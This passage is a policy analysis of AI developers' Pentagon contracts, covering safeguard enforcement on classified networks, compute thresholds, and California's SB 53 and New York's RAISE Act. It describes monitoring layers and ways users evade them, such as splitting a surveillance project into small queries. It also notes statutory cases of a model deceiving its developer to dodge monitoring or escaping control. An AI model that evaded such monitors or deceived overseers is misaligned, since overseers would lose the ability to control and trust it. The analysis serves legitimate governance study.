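Google's reported promise to adjust its filters at the government's request may conflict with its framework. Suppose Gemini became capable enough that the framework required a particular filter, and the Pentagon asked Google to loosen it. The Pentagon could enforce the contract, but the framework is largely a commitment that Google made to itself and can revise. Google could avoid the problem with a clause giving the framework precedence over the contract's other terms, but nobody outside the deal knows whether it asked for one.

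Outsiders have the least information about xAI. OpenAI has published some of its contract, and Anthropic's lawsuit made many facts about Claude Gov public, but the public has no comparable contract text or court record for Grok.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits a prompt to its models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud company or reseller. An army could use Claude for little of its core work under the standard terms, which prohibit using it to design weapons or to help with targeting and fire control. The surveillance section bans tracking people without their consent and lists "battlefield management" as an example.

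The policy lets Anthropic make exceptions in contracts with "certain governmental customers," fitting the restrictions to each customer's public mission and legal powers. Anthropic can do so if, "in Anthropic's judgment," the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. The policy doesn't list any restriction that the company can never relax, and it doesn't require Anthropic to publish the exceptions it grants.

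*Expanding access to Claude for government*, an earlier Anthropic announcement from around June 2024, is more specific. It describes exceptions that let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy. Anthropic kept its restrictions on disinformation, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, then its category for models without the most dangerous capabilities.

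That list turned out to describe the contracts at the time. By January 2026, Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations for defense customers. Anthropic could argue that a lawful military cyber operation isn't "malicious," so it never broke its own rule. But this shows how much a restriction's meaning depends on the company that wrote it. The limit to Safety Level 2 does not appear in the current policy either.

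The restrictions affected agencies that had no exception. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, citing Semafor, reports that the ban on surveillance caused problems for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic's terms for federal buyers who go through the reseller Carahsoft also require them to follow Anthropic's usage policy.

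For the other three developers, the contract probably matters more than the public usage policy. A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" terms would struggle to enforce a stricter rule in its public policy. The limits in OpenAI's published clauses bind the Pentagon because the Pentagon signed them.

### Enforcement on public and classified networks

A developer that runs its own public service can enforce its policy because every prompt passes through computers it controls. Anthropic described several layers of enforcement in plans published in October 2024. Classifiers score the user's prompt and then the model's answer as the model writes it, so the company can cut off a dangerous answer partway through. A slower system examines conversations afterward. A small model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, while people handle the difficult cases. When someone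 finds a new jailbreak, engineers retrain the classifiers to recognize it.

The developer can also act against the user. Anthropic's policy allows it to warn customers, slow their access, or suspend or ban them. This works best when the company can connect many prompts to one account, since fifty questions in a row about a toxin are more suspicious than one.

On a classified network, most of this depends on what the customer and the host permit. The public can learn a good deal about Claude Gov from the California court's undisputed facts, but for OpenAI it has only the company's description.

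| Tool | Anthropic's public service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | OpenAI's classified deployment, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes, but fewer | Yes |
| Classifiers that can block | Yes | No, the monitor only records a risk score | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers |
| Developer's review of use | Yes | No, Anthropic cannot see the scores | Cleared staff are "in the loop," with no details of what they see |
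| Warnings and bans | Yes | No technical means | OpenAI can end the contract |

The refusals survive because they are in the weights, which also makes them the hardest safeguard to correct.

Anthropic's safety framework allows for the missing filters. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse include blocking classifiers, but Anthropic can exempt trusted users. In the 2024 plans, it called vetting these partners a "compensating control." Such an exemption makes sense for a vaccine laboratory whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked. Vetting establishes whether a customer is trustworthy and has a good reason for access, but it can't reveal what thousands of the customer's employees ask a year later.

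A developer can have little view of how customers use its model even when the work isn't secret. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's commercial cloud, the company received data such as the volume of use, but not the customers' content. It could ask for information, and customers had to cooperate with reasonable requests. On the Pentagon's networks, asking was also almost the only way to learn how the model was used, as the Venezuela episode showed.

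### Can OpenAI verify compliance?

OpenAI says the design of its classified deployment will let it "independently verify" that the military doesn't cross the company's three red lines. These are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

The cloud-only rule is the weakest support for this claim. It gives OpenAI a place to run its classifiers, but Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude even though cloud companies hosted it for the Pentagon too. To verify how a customer uses its model, a developer also needs access to the logs, and OpenAI hasn't said who controls them.

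The classifiers are more useful. They could flag a request to compile files on everyone who attended a protest in Ohio, and OpenAI could update them when users found workarounds. They would be less reliable when a red line depends on facts outside the conversation. If an officer pastes in forty sets of coordinates and asks for a ranking, the text doesn't show whether a person will review each target before anyone fires. A list of phone numbers may not show which owners are American. An analyst could also split one surveillance project into hundreds of small, routine-looking questions.

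Thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build a safety system that deliberately refused lawful and otherwise safe requests, though he doesn't vouch for that view. If it is right, OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards is narrower than it sounds, because the same contract permits all lawful purposes. The March additions to the contract prohibit deliberate domestic surveillance, which gives OpenAI a basis for filters that enforce its own interpretation of the ban. Thezvi describes the deal as resting mainly on mutual trust and secondarily on the safety system, which seems a fair summary of the published terms.

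OpenAI's cleared staff could supply some of the missing context. An engineer who works beside a targeting team would know whether people really review the rankings. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many cleared staff it has, whether they can read users' prompts or what they should do if they find a violation. Secrecy rules would also limit what these employees could report to colleagues without clearances, and would let them tell the public almost nothing.

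When a reporter asked about the school strike in Iran, Amodei didn't know whether the military had used Claude. That is unsurprising for a company with no access to the logs. If OpenAI's system works as described, someone at the company should be able to answer the same question about ChatGPT. That would be an improvement, but it would still be well short of verifying all three red lines, and outsiders would have to take the company's word for the result. OpenAI can probably catch blatant violations that show up in the text of a conversation, but it hasn't published the evidence needed to support its broader claim.

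### Should companies set limits at all?

The Pentagon objects that corporate red lines give unelected executives a say in lawful military decisions. This objection is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual missions, and it would be equally strong if the supplier's values were worse than Anthropic's. Thezvi answers that a company can decide what to do with its own property without giving the Pentagon orders, and that the department can choose another supplier if it wants one that will follow every order.

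This argument is mostly about usage policies. It applies less to safety frameworks, because testing whether a fine-tuned model can help make a pathogen, or sabotages its user's work, doesn't dictate military decisions. The Pentagon and the cloud providers ran their own tests on each Claude model, so defenders of the companies' role overstate somewhat when they reply that no one else is doing this testing. But the developer knows how it trained the model and has the specialists and earlier results for comparison.

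The reply justifies having companies test their models, but not leaving the matter to them. Khlaaf's point about the conflict of interest applies fully to a seller whose contract is worth up to $200 million. Anthropic partly agrees. Its policy states that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. These third parties wouldn't need to challenge the military's authority over missions. A developer could give a cleared examiner its test results for a fine-tuned model without gaining any say over how the Pentagon used the model.

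## Whether a compute threshold would register the contract work

A company can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. Fine-tuning a model for the Pentagon would almost never take 10^26 operations on its own, so whether a law with that threshold covers the fine-tuned model depends on who did the fine-tuning and whether the threshold includes the computation used to train the original model.

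### How the counting works

A common estimate for training a language model is six operations (multiplications and additions) per weight for each token, a short fragment of text, in the training data. A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9×10^25 operations, just under the usual threshold. Legislators like to use compute as a measure because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

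A compute threshold could apply to each training run separately. A fine-tuned model would then exceed it only if the fine-tuning itself took more than 10^26 operations, and a developer could stay below it by splitting one large job into several smaller ones.

California's SB 53 instead counts a model's cumulative training compute. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

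### What the contract money could buy

Suppose a company rents chips at $2.50 an hour and each performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. That rate is about 40% of the top 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. The full $200 million ceiling of one Pentagon agreement would then buy 80 million chip-hours, or about 1.2×10^26 operations. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed at signing would buy about 1.2×10^24, or roughly 1% of the threshold.

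Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent, and developers increasingly train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit. SB 53 has no rule about precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. In a comment on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov writes that 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast as 16-bit but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. The prices below are assumptions chosen to show how the result changes.

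| Chip and arithmetic | Assumed price per hour | Useful operations per second | $200 million buys | $2 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | $2.50 | 4×10^14 | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^24 |
| H100, 16-bit | $4.00 | 4×10^14 | 7.2×10^25 | 7.2×10^23 |
| H100, 8-bit | $2.50 | 8×10^14 | 2.3×10^26 | 2.3×10^24 |
| B200, 16-bit | $5.00 | 9×10^14 | 1.3×10^26 | 1.3×10^24 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | $10.00 | 7×10^15 | 5.0×10^26 | 5.0×10^24 |

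The result for the full ceiling is sensitive to the assumed price of compute. With the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, $200 million would fall short of the threshold at any price above about $2.88 an hour. The result for the committed money is much less sensitive, since even the Rubin row reaches only 5% of 10^26.

The contracts pay for engineers, exercises and briefings as well as chips, so any one of them is very unlikely to cover the full cost of a training run above 10^26 operations.

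The contract sum doesn't cap the training, though, because a developer can add its own money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would spend $200 million in less than two days and $2 million in less than half an hour. It could therefore afford to train a much bigger military model than the Pentagon was paying for.

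The contract work would rarely need enough compute to reach the threshold. An archive of a billion words of intelligence reports is roughly 1.3 billion tokens. Training the 500-billion-weight model on it once would take about 4×10^21 operations, or 0.004% of the threshold, and would cost less than $7,000 on the H100 at $2.50 an hour. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute, because the model has to write many answers for people or software to score. But 10^24 operations, about 1% of the threshold, is a generous guess for the fine-tuning needed in most of the work described in the contracts.

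### Adding the fine-tune to the original model

The same fine-tune of 10^24 operations can fall above or below California's compute threshold, depending on the model the developer starts from.

| Base model | Total after fine-tuning | Above 10^26 if each run counts separately? | Above 10^26 under a running total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26 | 3.01×10^26 | No | Yes |
| 8×10^25 | 8.1×10^25 | No | No |

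Fine-tuning for a contract adds so little to a model's total training compute that it could push the model over the threshold only if the base model was already within 1% of it. So in practice, the base model's training compute determines whether a cumulative threshold covers the contract work.

For large base models this works well. No threshold applied to the fine-tuning alone would register a job as small as the ten examples that Qi and colleagues used. Under California's count, a model that was above the threshold before such a change is still above it afterward. (Whether the developer must then publish anything depends on a separate test, whether it has "substantially modified" the model.)

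A developer could train a smaller base model on classified weapons reports and give it abilities that the larger public model lacks, and it would still fall below the compute threshold. Legislators deliberately left such models out. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the threshold among several changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents.

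Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, creates another gap. A military customer might want a distilled model because it can run on modest hardware at a remote base. California's compute total includes modifications to "a preceding foundation model," but the small model has its own weights and isn't obviously a modification of the large one. The developer could reasonably start its count from zero, even though much of the small model's ability comes from the large one's training.

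An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate test for fine-tuning. As Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed the narrower SB 53. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have covered a model fine-tuned from a covered model, starting in 2027, if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. At $2.50 per H100-hour, $10 million buys about 5.8×10^24 operations. Fine-tuning paid for with the $2 million that the Pentagon committed to each company would have fallen well short of $10 million, so the vetoed test probably wouldn't have covered it either.

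### If an integrator or the government does the fine-tuning

So far the developer has modified its own model, but the Pentagon could do this instead, or a contractor such as Palantir, which builds other companies' models into military software.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the legal provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original's training compute. For a base model of 3×10^26 operations, an integrator would have to use more than 10^26 operations, which would cost about $174 million on H100s at $2.50 an hour each. For the base model of 8×10^25, the threshold is about 2.7×10^25 operations, or $46 million. A fine-tune of 10^24 operations is far below both thresholds.

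An integrator may not know how much computation the developer used. If it can't find out or make an estimate, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold, which for the most powerful class of models is a third of 10^25. That bar is much lower, at about $5.8 million, but still nearly three times what the Pentagon committed to each company. (Whether European law reaches a military model at all is a separate matter.)

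California's law has no such rule, and its definitions are hard to apply to an integrator. If Palantir obtained the weights of the larger base model and fine-tuned them on Army documents, the result would arguably still be a frontier model, since the compute total includes the original training run. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer," which the statute defines as a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Palantir would have used only 10^24 operations, and the company that used the other 3×10^26 didn't make the new version.

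On the most natural reading, nobody would have to give California a report on that version. A lawyer for the state could reply that the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, including the running total of compute, so anyone who adds to a large model is treated as having used the whole total. That reading is possible, but it gives very little weight to the words "the person has used." It would also make a university a frontier developer if it ran a small experiment on a large open model, which is hard to reconcile with a law whose stated aims include sparing smaller companies.

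The argument is much the same if Pentagon staff do the fine-tuning, though a state would also have trouble imposing duties on a federal department. Under the plan to copy commercial models into accredited government data centers, whether the developer has modified the model could depend on who runs the training job. If the developer's cleared engineers run it, the developer has made the modification, even though the government owns the computers. If officials run it with software the developer supplied, the developer can say that it did not modify the model.

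Cloud fine-tuning services are harder to classify. The customer uploads examples, the service adjusts the weights automatically, and the developer may never see the data. The developer arguably applies the modification when it runs the service on its own computers, but that argument is weaker when a cloud company hosts the service. The parties to a defense contract could therefore take a model out of California's count by having someone else do the fine-tuning, and they might do so for secrecy or convenience without thinking about state law.

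### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to figures Anthropic's chief science officer published on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan was mainly discussing a different measure of progress, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) highlighted the statement. Leading commercial models, and the government versions their developers make of them, can therefore no longer be assumed to exceed 10^26 operations.

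According to backslashN, Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less," and clarified on X that the number includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. If it had excluded that later training, California's running total could have brought these models back over the threshold. If the published number includes it, most of the 2026 models are below the threshold under either way of counting, and a fine-tune of 10^24 operations would lift very few of them above it.

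Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having been trained with more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that several versions of the smaller Opus line are below the threshold. If he is right, a Claude Gov model based on Fable would count as a frontier model in California and one based on an older Opus would not, even if Anthropic had changed both in the same way for the same customer. The public doesn't know which models Claude Gov is based on.

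Some of the models below the threshold also advanced the frontier of capabilities when Anthropic released them. This is a more serious problem for compute thresholds than the treatment of fine-tuning, because the most capable models no longer reliably exceed the threshold. The problem will probably get worse. Nesov estimates that improvements in training methods during 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. A developer that once needed 3×10^26 operations to reach a given level of ability could now reach it with about 10^26, and another threefold gain would put an equally capable model far below the threshold.

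Nesov's estimates also show how hard it is for outsiders to check how much compute a model used. Before the disclosure, he had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 operations. He now thinks this was too high, possibly by a factor of four. If so, a regulator relying on estimates like his would have put those models on the wrong side of the threshold. Outsiders would have even less information about a model fine-tuned inside a classified data center.

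Measuring something other than computation wouldn't necessarily help. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before any later training. Loss tracks ability more directly than computation does, but as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to turn a commercial model into a targeting assistant without changing the score.

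California may soon change its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer." The California Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A lower compute threshold would cover more base models, along with the government versions their developers make. It would not cover an integrator's version unless the legislature also changed the words "the person has used."

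*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the California legislature adopted them without a compute threshold, an integrator that fine-tuned a model for the Army could no longer claim an exemption because it had used too little computation.

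## What California and New York law require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The act probably requires a developer to publish a report on any new or substantially modified model it supplies to the Pentagon, if the model counts as a frontier model under the 10^26-operation threshold. However, the developer may redact much of the report for national security, and a secrecy term in the contract can override the duty to publish.

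Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The four companies with 2025 Pentagon agreements almost certainly qualify. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is about half of what the Pentagon committed to each company at signing, and 0.5% of each agreement's ceiling.

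In the table, "text" means the act's wording settles the answer. "Reading" means the answer is an interpretation of the wording and does not rest on a court or agency ruling.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover a government version? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes, if it is a large developer's frontier model | Text |
| Publish a transparency report | Yes, if the model is new or substantially modified and the Pentagon puts it to use | Reading |
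| Send the state summaries of internal-use assessments | Only for the developer's own use of the model | Reading |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, even before deployment | Text, but a reading for military incidents |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Text |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, even if the model is below the compute threshold | Text, but a reading for classified matters |

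The framework that SB 53 requires must apply to a developer's frontier models in general, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises reports only on "publicly deployed" ones. Anthropic follows a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company could therefore break a promise in the policy without violating its duty to follow the compliance framework, but it could face a penalty for departing from that framework, even over a model that only the military uses.

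### Supplying the Pentagon as deployment

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." The definition doesn't mention the public, so supplying a model to one customer on a secret network appears to count as deployment.

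In the act, "third party" most naturally means anyone other than the developer. A developer's lawyer could object that the phrase often means someone outside a contract, and the Pentagon has a contract with the developer. But the act exempts some access for testing, and outside testers normally have contracts with the developer too, so they wouldn't need an exemption if a contract kept them from being third parties. Even if the phrase excluded the Pentagon, it would include Palantir and the cloud companies that deliver models to military users.

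SB 53's reporting duty has no exemption for military models, although California's legislature had written one into another law a year earlier. That law, recorded in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but it exempts systems developed for defense or national security that are "made available only to a federal entity."

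The report must give the model's release date, its intended uses, the languages and types of output it supports, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Anthropic would have to name the languages a new version of Claude Gov supports, or justify leaving them out.

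The public still wouldn't learn what data a military model was trained on, because AB 2013 exempts the model and SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose training data.

### Prototypes and the exception for testing

Giving someone access to a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deploying it. The obvious example is a safety tester who gets a model before release. Since the 2025 agreements are for prototypes, a company could claim that everything under them is development or evaluation.

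Some of the work does count as evaluation or development. The Pentagon and the cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before using it. If a company copied a model into a government data center to train it on secret files, as the Pentagon has discussed, the main purpose at that stage would be development.

But the exception applies only when the access is for developing or evaluating the model itself. A logistics office that tries out a finished model may be testing its own workflow more than the model. An officer who uses ChatGPT to plan an operation isn't mainly evaluating the model, even if the contract is still a prototype agreement.

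On this reading, the exception ends when the Pentagon starts relying on the model for its work, and the report is due by then. A developer could delay the report by calling a long pilot an evaluation. The developer doesn't have to tell California it is using the exception, so the attorney general might never learn there was anything to dispute.

### When a fine-tuned model is "substantially modified"

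SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. The company therefore writes its own test, and the state can penalize it for not following that test.

AB 2013 includes a definition covering updates that materially change a system's functionality or performance, "including the results of retraining or fine tuning." A court might apply this definition to SB 53, but a developer would argue that the legislature could have repeated it there and chose not to.

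The answers below are all readings of SB 53's text, and they assume that the Pentagon puts the model to use.

| Government version | New report on delivery? |
|---|---|
| Unchanged copy of a public model | Probably not, if the developer has already reported on the public model |
| Same weights with a loosened filter | Probably not, because the model itself hasn't changed |
| Weights retrained to refuse less | Probably, if the change in behavior is large |
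| Further trained on government data | Probably, if the training adds significant abilities |
| Trained from scratch | Yes, if training took more than 10^26 operations |

Google could therefore loosen Gemini's filters at the Pentagon's request without having to file a new report with California. The vetoed SB 1047 went further. According to AGORA, it counted "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" as a modification and would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't pose unreasonable risks. That definition covered ways of making a model more dangerous without changing its weights, though the bill had an exception for conflicts with federal contracts.

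A developer could also write a poor test for retrained models. A framework that measured modifications by the amount of computation or data would miss the kind of change that Qi and colleagues produced with ten examples. A sensible test would be based on how the model's behavior changed, and a model that no longer refused most dangerous requests would easily meet it.

### The exclusion of lawful federal activity

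The framework and the assessments in the report cover "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

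The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." Legislators added this exemption and others by amendment, according to the California Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047 had no equivalent exemption.

The exclusion clearly covers a lawful military cyber operation, even if the model carries it out alone. It doesn't remove government versions of a model from the act, because it appears in the definition of catastrophic risk and not in the definitions of deployment or frontier model. A developer would still have to disclose the basic facts about a model even if every risk from it were excluded.

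The exclusion is less clear when a model escapes its operators' control during a lawful mission, or a spy steals its weights from a military server. It probably doesn't cover these risks, because they come from a malfunction or a theft, neither of which is a government activity. A developer could still argue that the government was acting lawfully, so the exclusion covers whatever followed. Fine-tuning in a company's own data center is the company's activity, even if the Pentagon pays for it.

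Under the narrower reading, a developer that trains a model on weapons reports must apply its framework to the risk that a thief or rogue employee could use the model to build a weapon. Under the broader reading, the developer would have little left to assess once the model was on a classified network.

### What the developer can black out

A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect national security, public safety, its trade secrets or its cybersecurity, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction and keep the unredacted document for five years.

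The published report on a government version might contain little more than the developer's contact details and a note that it had withheld the rest for national security. The public would still learn that a separate version existed. But the developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction," so if the model's existence were secret, the developer could argue that even the note would reveal too much.

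SB 53 doesn't give the state automatic access to the unredacted copy. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have requested the developer's full safety protocol, and outside auditors with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the audits among the provisions that legislators left out of SB 53. Even under SB 1047, an auditor would have needed a security clearance to examine a classified model, and a contract might have blocked the audit.

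### Duties that don't depend on deployment

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of its frontier models. The act doesn't define internal use, but the phrase seems to mean use by the developer. That would exclude a soldier's use of ChatGPT but probably include OpenAI's use of a military model in its own offices.

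This leaves a gap between the two kinds of reporting. If the Pentagon spends a year mainly evaluating a model, the developer hasn't deployed it and so doesn't have to produce a transparency report. The Pentagon's testing also doesn't count as the developer's internal use. California might therefore receive nothing about the model that year unless something went wrong.

Developers must report critical safety incidents involving any of their frontier models, including those they haven't deployed. A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights.

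They also include some cases in which a model deceives "the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. That wording wouldn't cover a model that deceived its Pentagon operators instead, so it is poorly suited to classified networks, where the customer may do most of the monitoring.

A developer also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the act doesn't require a developer to obtain that information. If the company learned of a classified incident, it couldn't simply send the details to state officials who lack clearances. The act allows redactions in documents that a developer publishes but doesn't do the same for incident reports, so the company would have to rely on the clauses under which the act yields to federal law and federal contracts.

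The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If the office approved a Pentagon standard, a developer could comply with SB 53 by reporting incidents only to the Pentagon, its customer.

The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

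If a company falsely announced that it had tested a government version of its model for bioweapons risk as thoroughly as its public models, the attorney general could sue even if the contract kept the test results secret. The ban on false statements doesn't clearly apply to a company that says nothing, and it wouldn't cover most claims about surveillance, because mass surveillance is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

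### Whistleblower protection

An employee could tell officials about a government version of a model that the company had kept out of its public reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees," whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects their reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk.

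The whistleblower sections define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a dangerous military model trained with far less than 10^26 operations, although the developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on it.

An OpenAI engineer who helps a combatant command install software might not be a covered employee, since safety assessment may not be part of the job. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer. These sections don't protect employees of Palantir or the Pentagon unless they also work for a frontier developer.

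If a covered employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

Neither law gives state officials access to classified information. An employee who gave classified test results to the attorney general could face federal prosecution even if California law allowed the disclosure. It is safer to report to a federal official with the right clearance, or to tell the attorney general only unclassified facts, such as the company's failure to run a test its framework requires.

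### When a federal contract overrides the act

Under its closing provisions, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a Pentagon contract forbids any public mention of a model, that term overrides the act's requirement to publish a report on it. The requirement still applies if the contract does not address disclosure.

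The exception is harder to apply to contracts that require the Pentagon's approval before publication. The word "strictly" suggests that it covers only a developer that can't obey both the act and the contract, so the developer would have to request approval and be refused before relying on it. The exception also applies only "to the extent" of the conflict, so a developer that couldn't publish its report would still have to follow its framework and keep the full document.

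The Pentagon and its supplier can therefore cancel a state reporting duty by agreement, and the act doesn't require them to tell California.

The exception may be narrower than the legislature intended. It requires a contract with a "frontier developer," meaning one that trained or began training a frontier model. Anthropic signed its 2025 agreement itself, but separate companies signed the other three agreements, and there is no sign that any of them trained a model. The act defines "affiliate" but uses the term only when adding up revenue, so the exception, read literally, would cover Anthropic's agreement and possibly none of the others. It also wouldn't apply when a model reaches the military through Palantir's contract.

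Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors reading the exception narrowly. A judge might still find this argument too technical when the parent company plainly supplies the model. The companies could avoid the dispute by having the developer sign the contract too.

SB 1047 had nearly the same exception, but it applied only to the section on developers' safety duties, so it did not let a contract override the bill's whistleblower protections, which were in another section. SB 53's exception covers the whole act. SB 1047 also stated that a model's other uses remained covered after a federal agency had used it. SB 53 has no such statement, but the words "to the extent" should have the same effect, so a secrecy clause for a military version of Gemini shouldn't excuse Google from reporting on the public one.

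### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended act copies California's definitions of deployment, frontier model and catastrophic risk, and its rules on transparency reports and redactions. The same readings of California's law therefore apply in New York to a government version of a model, though the state has not yet had a chance to enforce the act.

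The sources for the remaining differences are the text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the comparison in Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for federal contracts | Yes | No |
| Territory | No stated limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
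| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If a federal incident standard applies instead | The state need not receive a copy | The state receives a copy |
| Whistleblower rules for frontier developers | Yes | No, the 2026 amendments removed them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Company disclosure statement | No | Yes, at least every two years |

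The RAISE Act has no exception for federal contracts, so a Pentagon secrecy clause would not by itself excuse a developer from publishing a report. The developer could redact the report for national security, or argue that federal law overrides state law.

The territorial limit in New York's act could exclude some government versions. If a company trained a model in California and the Pentagon ran it in Virginia, the act might not apply. If soldiers at Fort Drum in New York used it over a network, the state could argue that the model operated partly there. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply beyond the state's borders, so SB 53 may also have an unwritten territorial limit.

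New York also defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organization, so the Pentagon cannot be a frontier developer when its own staff fine-tune a model. Whether the act covers private integrators is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the act covers them. Palantir would not be covered if it only connected Claude to its software, but its status would be less clear if it retrained the weights.

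The original RAISE Act would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendments removed that provision, so a small distilled model for a remote base may fall outside both New York's act and California's.

The disclosure statement identifies the company, its major owners and its contacts, but not its models, so filing one wouldn't reveal a government version. But the state office that administers the act can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could try to require a confidential list of modified versions without new legislation, a power that California's agency lacks.

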